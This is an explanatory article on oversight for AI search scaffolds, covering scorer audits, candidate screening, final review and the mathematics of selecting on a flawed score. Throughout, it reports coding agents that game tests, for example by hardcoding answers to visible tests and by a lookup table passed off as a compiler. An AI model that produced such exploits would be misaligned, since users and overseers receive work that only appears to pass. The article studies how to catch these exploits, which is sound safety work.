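# Where to place oversight in AI search scaffolds: the objective, the candidate pool or the final selection

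## What a search scaffold does and where it can be checked

A search scaffold is a program that has an AI model propose many candidate solutions to a task, scores each one with an explicit function and acts on the one with the best score. The model is usually a large language model, which produces text or code in response to a prompt. Engineers use search scaffolds to repair software, speed up algorithms, look for mathematical constructions and guide agents (models that act through tools) around websites.

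The scorer is the function that ranks the candidates. It may be a test suite, a simulator, a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) or another language model acting as judge. Each only approximates the true objective, which is what the people running the search want. A candidate that scores high through a flaw in the scorer but does not serve the true objective is called a scorer exploit, or reward hack. To keep exploits out of use, overseers can examine the scorer, the candidates, or only the candidate that the scaffold selects. Their choice affects which exploits they catch and how useful the search remains.

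### The loop and its common forms

The scaffold prompts the model with the task, and the model returns a candidate. The scorer gives the candidate a number. After enough repetitions the scaffold compares the numbers and selects the highest. A one-off search ends there, while a repeated search puts the winners into new prompts, so that the next round starts from them. The candidate pool is the set of proposals from which the scaffold selects. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, write the procedure as a single optimisation:

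p* = argmax V(p), over all p in A(π, Q, C)

Here Q is the problem, π is the model with its weights fixed, and C is the computing budget. A(π, Q, C) is the set of candidates that the search reaches, V is the scorer, and p* is the winning candidate.

In best-of-N, the simplest case, the scaffold draws N candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. Each candidate is complete before it is scored. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) drew 16 patches for each of 500 real software issues. With the model Qwen3-32B, a random pick from the 16 resolved 22.6% of the issues, and a perfect selector would have resolved 51.4%. Scoring does not always require running the code. Raghavendra and colleagues had one model explore the code base and write a checklist, then had a second model grade each patch against it by reading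 alone. The pipeline in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, instead runs existing and newly generated tests on each patch and submits the patch with the highest combined pass rate.

Tree search scores candidates before they are finished. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaffold for web tasks such as finding a product in a shop. The scaffold keeps a queue of pages and takes the most promising one, and a model rates that page from 0 to 1 on its progress toward the goal. If the rating clears a threshold, or the scaffold has used up its budget of 20 pages, it returns to the best page so far and continues from there. Otherwise the agent suggests up to five next actions, and the scaffold executes each of them and adds the resulting pages to the queue. Every step therefore produces partial candidates that can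 be scored, such as a half-filled shopping basket. Because the scaffold has to click to learn where a click leads, it acts on the site while it searches. With GPT-4o, search raised the success rate on 910 tasks from 18.9% to 26.4% without retraining. Partial scores are harder to get in programming. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) describes a formulation in which an unfinished program always earns zero, because the reward is the share of tests that the complete program passes.

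Evolutionary search builds new candidates from earlier ones over many rounds. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that existing systems share. The scaffold picks parents from a database of programs, usually favouring high scores, and a language model edits one parent or combines several. An evaluation function runs and scores every new program, which is then added to the database. Few of these programs contribute to the final result. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each and traced the final program back to the initial one. The median chain was six generations long on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. With chains that short, one bad parent can account for a good part of the final program.

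### An objective written in code

In all of these searches, ordinary code selects among the candidates, and the scorer determines which ones it picks. The model's dispositions, the tendencies it acquired in training, influence which candidates enter the pool. Koh and colleagues ran the same agent on 200 web tasks, both without search and with different scorers. It succeeded on 24.5% of the tasks without search, 30.0% with a weaker model as scorer, 37.0% with GPT-4o, and 43.5% when the scorer had access to the true outcome.

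A scaffold can therefore push toward an objective that the model does not share and may never have been told about. A model with no general inclination to cheat will still occasionally produce an exploit. Suppose one patch in twenty special-cases the tests, independently of the others. A pool of 16 then has a 56% chance of containing at least one such patch, and if that patch scores highest, the scaffold keeps it. Strong selection on a flawed score can even lower the true objective. The model's dispositions still matter, because the scorer can only select from the solutions proposed, and a model more inclined to special-case tests will put more such patches in the pool.

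Although this selection is blind, people can read the objective. AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent from Google DeepMind, takes a problem statement, an initial program and an evaluation function from its user. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system cannot modify the evaluation function. Bérczi (2026), a mathematician who worked with AlphaEvolve, writes in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* that it "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness", the fixed code that runs and scores each candidate. The scorer is a file that an auditor can read line by line, test on invented candidates, and rerun after changing a scoring weight. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights as easily.

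An example in Google Cloud's guide to AlphaEvolve shows how much can hang on one line. The task is to evolve a program that wins matches in a tournament. Counting wins alone leaves many programs tied, so the guide adds partial credit for points:

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible)

The guide requires w to be less than 1. If a user sets it to 3, a program that wins two matches and takes 40% of the points scores 3.2, while a program that wins one match and takes 80% of the points scores 3.4. The search would then rank the program with fewer wins higher. An auditor can find this error by calculating scores by hand before the search generates any candidates.

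Scorers that contain a model are harder to inspect because an auditor can read only part of them. In Koh and colleagues' web agent, the readable part is a prompt and a rule that converts the model's verdicts on whether a page is a success into 1, 0.5 or 0 and averages twenty of them. The basis for those verdicts is in the model's weights, so an auditor has to probe the model with examples.

### Three placements, and one patch

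Wei and colleagues' formula has a term for each place where oversight can go. An objective audit examines, tests or repairs the scorer V. A candidate screen removes members of the pool A before the scaffold ranks them or uses them as parents. A final review examines only the winner p*, before anyone uses it. The checker may be a person, an ordinary program or a model. A trusted monitor is a model that its operators have better grounds to trust than the model it checks, and it is often the weaker of the two.

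In an invented example, a function that reads dates fails on two-digit years. A coding agent drafts 16 patches, and the scorer counts how many of 20 tests each one passes. All 20 tests concern two-digit years, and the agent can read them. Patch 4 repairs the function properly but passes only 18, because the other two tests require an error message with wording that nobody asked for. Patch 11 leaves the function broken and adds conditions that return the expected date for each exact input string in the tests. It passes all 20, so the scaffold selects it.

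*The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this behaviour "visible-test overfitting" and lists it among the reward hacks of coding agents. In a larger example, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to write a C compiler. One agent precomputed the expected outputs of the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The tree-search scaffold, AIDE, chose this table over an earlier candidate from the same run, a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

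An audit of the objective in the date example takes place before the agent has written anything. The auditor has the tests and the scoring rule, and can notice that the agent will see every input the scorer uses. One repair is to hide some of the tests. The benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) holds back a random 30% of its test cases, up to ten, without the agents' knowledge. If six of the 20 tests were hidden, Patch 11 could contain only 14 memorised answers and would lose to Patch 4. The auditor might also delete the two tests about wording. But the auditor never sees Patch 11, and any flaw the audit misses stays in the scorer for the whole run. Bäuerle and colleagues describe a similar audit for AlphaEvolve in which, before launch, the user tries the evaluation function in a sandbox and a critique agent scans the set-up for known reward-hacking patterns.

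A candidate screen examines the patches themselves, and can use signs from *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks. The checker extracts the literal strings and numbers from a patch, compares them with those in the tests and looks at each match, because a shared exact output is much more suspicious than a shared zero. The checker can also change a special-cased input slightly to see whether the patch still works. Patch 11 fails both checks, so the screen removes it and Patch 4 wins. But the person or program doing the screening doesn't know in advance which patch would have won, so they have to examine all 16. Reading is also a weak method for catching exploits that contain no suspicious line. In another case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent built a database with a separate handler for each type of query. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out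 ones, because the handlers could not work together.

In evolutionary search, the screen also stops an exploit from being used as a parent for new programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes an automatic screen that returns only correct, top-ranked programs to the database. EvoMaestro adds a manual one, a "Ban" command that lets an expert stop a program from being used as a parent in future. The expert who tested EvoMaestro for a week used the command to prune unproductive lines, but it would work equally well against an exploit he recognised.

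The final reviewer sees only Patch 11, not Patch 4 or any other candidate. With one patch to examine, the reviewer has time to read slowly, run new inputs and ask a colleague, and will very probably notice a list of conditions copied from the tests. Rejecting Patch 11 protects the user from a bad patch but doesn't provide a good one, unless the scaffold then offers the runner-up for another review. Similarly, a reviewer in the C compiler run could have rejected the lookup table without learning that a partly working compiler existed.

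Final review can also come too late. Software patches do little harm while they run in a sandbox, but a web agent that explores a live shop may place an order during the search. *WebOperator* (2025) handles such irreversible steps with two checks. Before a click, the scaffold judges from the button's label whether the action looks harmless, and only this check can prevent the order. After a click, it inspects the network traffic for requests that usually change data on the server. If it finds one, it discards the earlier pages and restarts the search from the new state.

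### Errors and costs

A check can miss a bad candidate by passing it, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a good one. "Bad" and "good" refer to the true objective, so false alarms are hard to count when the only reference is another imperfect scorer. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the benchmark's own tests but did poorly on their checklist. Another model judged that 54% of the failed checklist items identified a substantive problem, such as an unhandled edge case or an unfixed root cause, and that the other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise misdirected. Counting every disagreement with the tests as a false alarm would have overstated how often the checklist was wrong. An auditor can make corresponding errors through the scorer. If it overlooks a flaw, every candidate that uses the flaw gets through, and if its repair is too strict, the scorer rejects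 good candidates.

Oversight has three drawbacks for the search, one of which is the computation that checks require. A final review adds one check per run, while screening the whole pool adds one for each of the N candidates. For AlphaEvolve, that could mean tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, which is too many for people to read each one. Designers can reduce the computation by checking selectively. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) uses a small model to score a coding agent's proposed actions before execution, and adds further verification only at steps where the scores suggest it is needed. A screen that uses little computation can even reduce the total. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports an experiment with the open-source system OpenEvolve in which each candidate first went through two trial evaluations. Only those above a minimum score went on to the full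 evaluation, which used 15 examples with five runs each.

Screening can also remove good candidates. If Patch 4 contains a table of month names that also appear in the tests, a crude screen may reject it along with Patch 11, and the scaffold will then select a worse patch. In an evolutionary search, rejecting a program also eliminates every program that would have descended from it.

The third drawback is that some runs return nothing. This happens when a final review rejects the winner or a screen removes every candidate. How much an empty run matters depends on the use. A developer can rerun a failed bug fix that evening, but an AlphaEvolve experiment may take several days and thousands of model calls before there is a winner to review.

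## What the mathematics says about selecting on a flawed score

### Why winners score too high

A scorer can be right on average and still overestimate the candidates it ranks first. A candidate ranks high partly because it is good and partly because the error in its score is favourable, and the winner of a large pool usually has a good deal of both advantages. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth tends to overpay.

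A short derivation gives the size of the effect. Let each candidate's score be s = T + X, where T is its true value and X the error. Let T and X be independent and normally distributed around zero. The covariance of T with the score is then var(T), and the variance of the score is var(T) + var(X). For normal variables, the ratio of these two numbers converts a score into an expected true value:

expected T at score s = s × var(T) / (var(T) + var(X))

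expected X at score s = s × var(X) / (var(T) + var(X))

The expected error grows in proportion to the score, so the top-scoring candidate has the largest expected error. If true value and error both have a variance of 1, the top-scoring of 16 candidates has an average score of 2.50, half of it true value and half error. The top-scoring of 1,000 has an average score of 4.58 and an average true value of 2.29. More search still helps, but it raises the true value by only half as much as the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula and point out that with this kind of noise the true value always rises with the score.

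If an audit of the objective halves the typical size of the scorer's errors, the best of 16 candidates is worth 1.58 instead of 1.25. The unrepaired scorer would need about 48 candidates to do as well.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, calls this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The survey suggests that this form is the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. The corrected score is an estimate of how good the winner really is. The correction shrinks every score by the same factor, so the winner stays the same unless the auditor knows that some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 from an erratic test with a factor of 0.5 becomes 1.5, so it should lose to a score of 2.5 from a steadier test with a factor of 0.8, which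 becomes 2.

Selection works less well when large errors are more common than large true values. Suppose that 99 candidates in 100 receive a score equal to their true value, and that the remaining one's score is too high by an amount that exceeds any number t above 1 with probability 1/t². True values are normal with variance 1, as before. About one candidate in 3.5 million has a true value above 5, while one in 2,500 has an error above 5. In a pool of 16, these errors have little effect, and the winner's true value still averages more than 1.5, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer. In a pool of a million, the largest error is typically around 100. No true value comes near that, so the candidate with the largest error wins, and its true value is on average about the same as that of a candidate picked at random.

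In that example, errors affect good and bad candidates alike, so selection loses its benefit without doing harm. For the winner to be worse than a random pick, large errors have to occur mostly in low-value candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses such a case, in which true values have an exponential tail, errors have a much heavier one, and the largest errors fall mostly on poor candidates. A very high score is then more likely to come from error than from value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that the loss can be infinite if the spread of the errors may depend on the true value. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful as the tail of the error gets heavier. Exploits in code are plausibly a harmful case, since a patch that memorises the expected outputs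 scores well without fixing the bug.

Selection can fail this way even when the errors are not heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the example of a scorer that is exact except for candidates whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average. Their scores include normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the very high scores go to these mediocre candidates, yet the errors average zero at every level of true value, so a check for bias alone would not detect the problem.

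### How far to search

The usual measure of how hard a search selects is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between what the model produces by itself and what comes out of the selection. It is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the selection has made them. For best-of-N it follows from N alone. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score lower than a given output. A single draw is equally likely to land at any u between 0 and 1, while the winner of N draws has density N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is therefore the average of log N + (N − 1) log u among winners, and since log u averages −1/N there,

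KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula assumes that no two candidates tie. It gives 1.8 for 16 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, so each further unit requires almost three times as many candidates.

Gao and colleagues used this distance to measure how the true objective responds to selection. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true objective and labelled pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, used them as scorers, and watched the large model's verdict as N grew. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the base model's average set to zero, the results fitted

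true value = d(α − βd)

Here α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β is the rate at which the gain decays. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where α − 2βd = 0, and its peak value is α²/(4β). It returns to the base model's level at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at about 1,400 candidates and the return to the base level at about 200 billion, so best-of-N declines slowly after its peak. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it with N up to 60,000.

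Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, where selection reaches outputs unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The fit has two limits for search scaffolds. First, the experiments used GPT-3 models, which Gao and colleagues thought too weak to manipulate a scorer on purpose, and they warn that the laws may break once models can. Second, reinforcement learning (training the model on its scores) used far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, so one can't use a best-of-N curve to predict where an evolutionary search will peak.

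The 2022 law has no explicit term for how much the scorer has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of pairwise comparisons behind the scorer and K the KL budget, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

The first term arises because M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and even the best of that many normal draws exceeds the average by only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. Selection beyond that point has no more information to use. K should therefore grow in step with log M, and since K is close to log N in best-of-N, the pool should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The maximum gain rises very slowly with more data, and doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion.

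Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true objective and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest scorer, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth much more firmly than the exact formula. In the proof, the scorer assigns each response its expected true value given the comparisons. With such a scorer, the benefit of extra selection levels off, but the extra selection does no harm. A decline therefore requires a scorer that is wrong on average about the responses it selects.

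### When selection becomes reward hacking

Khalaf and colleagues use this rise and fall to define reward hacking at inference time, when the model is in use and its weights are fixed. Their definition covers selection methods with one setting, such as N, where raising the setting raises both the expected score and the KL divergence from the base model. Hacking occurs if there is a threshold beyond which the expected true value is lower than at the threshold, even though the expected score and the divergence keep rising. The largest such threshold is the hacking threshold. Hacking in this sense is a property of a method at a given setting, so the selection of one exploit doesn't establish it.

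A small example shows how low the threshold can be. Suppose that 1% of a model's candidates are worthless exploits that outscore everything else, and that the scorer ranks the other 99% correctly, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 0.99. The average true value of the winner is

N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1)

The first factor is the benefit of choosing among more candidates, and the second is roughly the chance that the pool contains no exploit. A single draw is worth 0.49 on average. The product peaks at 0.81 with 9 or 10 candidates, and with 69 or more, the search does worse than a single draw.

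In a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", Khalaf and colleagues prove that the true value has at most one turning point as N in best-of-N, or the equivalent setting in similar methods, increases. The true value may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start, so hacking is not the only possible outcome, despite the theorem's title. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to analyze when best-of-N keeps improving and when hacking sets in.

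### Two verdicts on best-of-N

Whether best-of-N is a good way to use a flawed scorer, given the right N, is a matter of dispute. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure loss as the gap in expected true reward between the selected response and that of some better comparison policy. They describe the scorer by ε, the root of its mean squared error on the base model's ordinary outputs. They describe the base model by its coverage, a number that is low when the model already produces the comparison policy's good responses fairly often. Leaving out logarithms and the range of rewards, best-of-N guarantees

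loss ≲ coverage/N + ε√N

A larger pool is more likely to contain a good response, which shrinks the first term. The second term grows because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely as it was, so the mean squared error among winners can be N times the error among ordinary outputs. With the best choice of N, the loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in general. The best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, that is a tenfold difference, ignoring constants.

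The paper also presents a method that reaches the lower figure. The method gives no weight to responses that score below a cut-off, lets the weight rise only linearly above it, and then samples. Its guarantee does not worsen as N grows. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches that guarantee's dependence on ε only under the stricter condition that the base model is not too unlikely to produce any response the comparison policy would give.

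Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected response is better than a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting half. They measure scorer error by how often the scorer misorders two ordinary outputs. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and no other way of choosing among samples does substantially better. If N is too large, best-of-N still leads to reward hacking. To prevent this, they propose drawing N candidates and returning one at random from the top 1/M of them by score. The harm from scorer error then depends on M, which the user sets, and does not grow with N.

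Both results are correct, but one measures win rate and the other measures average reward. A win rate counts how often one response beats another, but not by how much. For example, a scaffold's patches might be slightly better than the base model's 99 times in 100, adding 1 unit of value each time. If the remaining patch deletes a customer's data and loses 1,000 units, the scaffold has a 99% win rate but loses about 9 units per patch on average. The proofs that best-of-N is suboptimal rely on rare responses like this, where the score is wrong about something important, and these responses barely affect a win rate. When the true reward is simply right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent and the two results agree.

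Sriraman and Block argue that win rate suits conversation and creative writing, where people can say which answer they prefer but not by how much. Expected reward is the better guide for oversight meant to prevent rare, serious damage. They also prove that a low rate of misordering puts no general limit on the loss in expected reward. So even if an auditor finds that a scorer agrees with experts on 98% of pairs, we still know little about how bad its worst selection could be.

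### Selecting less greedily

Huang and colleagues' method and Sriraman and Block's variant both keep the flawed scorer but change how the scaffold uses its scores. Soft best-of-N, a simpler rule of the same kind, chooses candidate i with probability proportional to e^(λ × score of i). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the date-reading example, where the exploit passed 20 tests and the genuine repair passed 18, a λ of 0.5 still makes the exploit 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the repair.

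The right λ depends on how the scorer fails. Khalaf and colleagues show that at the hacking threshold, the true value and the score's rank are uncorrelated among the selected outputs, so relying more heavily on the score brings no further gain. Finding that threshold requires a person or a more expensive judge to supply true values for a sample of candidates, which amounts to a small audit of the objective. Another approach is to change the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, selection with a pessimistic score kept improving as N grew, while ordinary best-of-N improved and then got worse.

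Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, come with a guarantee that requires no knowledge of how the scorer fails. A quantilizer ranks the base distribution's outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. Whatever non-negative cost an output may carry, seen or unseen by the scorer,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

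A quantilizer chooses from the top fraction q of outputs, which makes each output at most 1/q times as likely as before, so it can raise average damage by at most that factor. If ordinary patches cause an average of $10 in damage, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most $100 on average, even if the scorer ranks destructive patches highest. The selection rule of Sriraman and Block is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, approximated from a finite sample. Best-of-N has a similar bound with N in place of 1/q, but its guarantee weakens with every candidate drawn.

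In the example with 1% exploits, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns an exploit one time in ten, and its average true value is 0.85, slightly more than best-of-N achieves at its peak. Both figures hold for a pool of any size.

The bound is a serious drawback when the user wants something exceptional. If one candidate in a million is a new mathematical construction, this quantilizer returns it at most once in 100,000 attempts. The bound is also relative to the base distribution, so it gives little protection when the model often proposes exploits. In an evolutionary search the factors multiply, because each round selects from the descendants of the last. Three rounds of choosing parents from the top tenth can make a line of descent 1,000 times as likely as under random choice.

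### What an audit of the objective can promise

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should not build agents that search for the plan an evaluator will rate highest. A plan can get a high rating because it serves the intended purpose or because the evaluator misjudges something in it, and a search for high ratings does not distinguish between the two. A stronger search considers more plans and finds more of the evaluator's mistakes, so the evaluator has to be right about everything the search can reach. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with a child who cares about how his mother would rate his plans. Only the second child has a reason to look for plans that would fool her. Turner advises building agents that value the outcome and use evaluations only to help them think.

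One reply is that any agent has to compare plans somehow, so even an agent with good values has an internal evaluator that can go wrong. Turner answers that such an agent would not want to deceive its own judgement and would avoid plans that might. That may hold for agents, but it does not apply to a search scaffold, where ordinary code picks the candidate with the highest score.

A better reply for scaffolds is that the argument depends on the search being very powerful. Sixteen patches from a model trained largely on human code will mostly look like human code, and a decent test suite may score all of them correctly. Quantilizers are based on the same reasoning. This reply weakens as the pool grows, and it is weak for evolutionary search, which moves further from ordinary code with each generation.

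The evaluator can also improve as the search goes on. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining the reward model k times along the way, each time on fresh output, raises the final true value by β × d × log k, provided that α and β stay constant. Retraining counteracts the decay that comes from unfamiliar outputs but does nothing about ordinary noise. Finally, some evaluators leave very little to exploit, such as a program that checks formal proofs, as long as the theorem is stated correctly. Even a reliable pass/fail check, though, is more likely to let an error through when a scaffold can keep trying until something passes.

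These replies make Turner's conclusion a matter of degree, and the example with 1% exploits shows how much an audit can help. Suppose an audit closes nine exploits in ten, so that only 0.1% of candidates still exploit the scorer. The best pool size rises from about 10 to about 31, and the winner's average value rises from 0.81 to 0.94. But the best size grows only with the square root of the factor by which the audit reduces exploits, and a user who relies on the repaired scorer to choose among 1,000 candidates still has a 63% chance of getting an exploit. An objective audit is therefore safest with small pools or with a rule that limits how hard the scaffold selects.

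The auditor's choice of test candidates also matters. The chance that the winner is an exploit can be as high as N times the share of exploits among ordinary candidates. To show from random candidates that a search with N = 1,000 returns an exploit at most 5% of the time, the auditor would have to show that at most one candidate in 20,000 is an exploit. That takes about 60,000 candidates without a single exploit (at 95% confidence). The auditor could instead run the search 60 times and examine the 60 winners. This generates just as many candidates, but someone has to read only 60 of them. If one is an exploit and the auditor repairs the scorer, the auditor has to start the count again, because the repaired scorer will pick different winners.

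## What the mathematics says about screening first or checking last

### When the order makes no difference

A scaffold can check every candidate and then rank those that pass, or rank every candidate and then check from the top of the list. Both procedures return the same winner if no two candidates have the same score and the check gives each candidate a fixed pass or fail verdict that depends only on that candidate.

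Screening first returns the highest-scoring candidate among those that pass. Checking from the top goes through the candidates in descending order of score and stops at the first one that passes. Every candidate above that one has failed, so it is also the highest-scoring candidate that passes. If nothing passes, both procedures return nothing.

The verdicts may be partly random. For example, a language model might judge the same patch differently on another day. In that case, the two procedures are equally likely to return any given candidate, as long as the checker judges each candidate only once and the order doesn't affect its judgement.

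Screening first and checking last differ only in the number of checks. In the date-reading example, a screen takes 16 checks to arrive at Patch 4, while a reviewer who rejects Patch 11 and asks for the runner-up gets there in two. The number of checks needed when working down the list equals the rank of the first candidate that passes.

### Sixteen candidates and an imperfect check

An invented example shows what the check achieves whether it comes first or last. Each of N = 16 candidates has a 10% chance of being bad, and every bad candidate outscores every good one. The check misses 10% of the bad candidates and raises a false alarm on 5% of the good ones. These events are independent.

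Without a check, the winner is good only if all 16 candidates are good, which has a probability of 0.9^16, or 18.5%. With a screen, a bad candidate wins if at least one of them gets through. Each candidate has a 10% chance of being bad and then a 10% chance of being missed, so

chance of a bad winner = 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)^16 = 14.9%

| Procedure | Average number of checks | Runs that deliver a bad result | Runs that deliver nothing | Bad share of delivered results |
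|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 81.5% | 0% | 81.5% |
| Screen all 16, then rank | 16 | 14.9% | almost 0% | 14.9% |
| Rank, then check down the list | 2.4 | 14.9% | almost 0% | 14.9% |
| Check the winner only, stop on a veto | 1 | 8.1% | 74% | 32% |
| Take the first random candidate that passes | 1.2 | 1.2% | almost 0% | 1.2% |

Checking down the list takes 2.4 checks on average, about 1.5 on bad candidates and 0.9 on good ones. The number of checks stays low even in a very large pool with many exploits at the top, because the checker eventually passes an exploit by mistake and stops. With a 10% miss rate, this happens after about ten exploits on average.

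After the screen, only 1.2% of the surviving candidates are bad, yet 14.9% of the winners are. The screen removes nine bad candidates in ten but doesn't change the scores of those it misses, so any bad survivor outranks the good candidates. A larger pool makes this worse. With 100 candidates, 63% of winners are bad, and the pool can have no more than five candidates if that figure is to stay below 5%. A screen with a 10% miss rate therefore leaves the same risk as an objective audit that closes nine exploits in ten.

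Taking the first random candidate that passes avoids this concentration, and its 1.2% rate of bad results holds for a pool of any size. But the user gets only an average good candidate. If the scorer ranks good candidates correctly and their values follow a normal distribution, the best good survivor is worth about 1.7 standard deviations more than an average one. That gain outweighs the extra bad winners unless the harm from a bad result equals more than about ten standard deviations of quality. That much harm is plausible for a patch that corrupts a database, but it is a high estimate for a slightly slower sorting routine. A compromise is to pick at random from the four highest-scoring survivors, as a quantilizer would. This returns a bad candidate about 4% of the time, and its good results are worth about 1.1 standard deviations more than average.

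The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent, because several candidates may use the same exploit. Suppose all the bad candidates on a task are copies of one exploit, and the check recognises nine exploits in ten but misses every copy of the tenth. Averaged over many tasks, only 8.1% of winners are now bad, which is better than before. But all the failures fall on the tasks whose exploit the check misses, where 81.5% of winners are bad, the same as with no check. Rerunning the search or going further down the list doesn't help on those tasks.

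Shared misses also reduce the value of a second check. If every candidate has to pass two checks with independent errors, the miss rate falls from 10% to 1% and the share of bad winners from 14.9% to 1.6%. If the two checks miss the same exploits, the second catches nothing more. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proposes a way to divide a computing budget between generating candidates and verifying them. Its model for choosing how many times to call the same verifier includes the correlation between those calls.

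### Where the equivalence fails

The equivalence assumes that the runner-up replaces a rejected winner. If a veto ends the run instead, the share of runs with a bad result falls to 8.1%, but 74% of runs return nothing, and 32% of the results returned are bad. Restarting the whole search after each veto takes nearly four runs on average, or 62 candidates, and 32% of the final results are still bad. Going down the original list requires fewer candidates and is safer. A pool of 16 contains only 1.6 bad candidates on average, so the checker soon gets past them, whereas a fresh pool will probably have another exploit at the top.

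Screening first and checking last stop being equivalent in evolutionary search, because survivors become parents. If the scaffold breeds from the top four of the 16 candidates in the example, about 40% of the parents are bad without a screen and about 4% with one. A check at the end runs only after the earlier rounds, when exploits may already have filled the pool.

A check may also take too many resources to run on every candidate, leaving a choice between a crude check on all of them and a careful check on a few. Suppose the careful check has the same 5% rate of false alarms but misses only 1% of bad candidates. Working down the list with it takes 2.6 checks on average and leaves 1.6% of winners bad, while screening every candidate with the crude check takes 16 checks and leaves 14.9% bad. The careful check therefore leaves fewer bad winners, and it also uses fewer resources overall unless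 each careful check takes more than about six times as many as a crude one.

A cheap screen can also reduce scoring costs, as in the OpenEvolve experiment. In the example, about 86% of the pool passes the screen and is scored, so screening first saves money overall if checking a candidate costs less than about a sixth of the cost of scoring it. A quick test that a program compiles may be cheap enough when scoring requires an hour-long simulation.

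The equivalence applies only to which candidate the scaffold returns. Candidates can also do harm while they run, such as when a web agent places an order during its search, so a check against that harm has to come before the run.

Finally, a verdict or a score may depend on the other candidates. A reviewer who reads 16 patches in an afternoon gives each one less attention than a reviewer who reads two. But someone who has seen the same odd list of conditions in four patches may recognise an exploit that looked harmless in the first. If programs earn their scores by playing each other in a tournament, screening out one cheating program changes the results of all its opponents and may change the ranking.

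### The price of false alarms

False alarms shrink the pool of good candidates. If the candidates' values follow a normal distribution and the scorer ranks them correctly, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 8 is 1.42 above, and the best of 4 is 1.03 above. Rejecting half of 16 good candidates at random therefore lowers the average value of the selected candidate by 0.34 standard deviations, and rejecting half of the remaining eight lowers it by another 0.39. At the 5% rate in the example, random false alarms lower it by less than 0.03, because the best candidate usually survives and the second-best is close in value when it doesn't.

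A user can therefore use a fairly strict screen without losing much value if its false alarms are random. Suppose a stricter setting lowers the miss rate from 10% to 2% but rejects half of the good candidates. The share of bad winners falls from 14.9% to 3.2%, and good winners lose about a third of a standard deviation in value. Drawing 32 candidates instead of 16 would recover most of that loss but would raise the share of bad winners to 6.2%.

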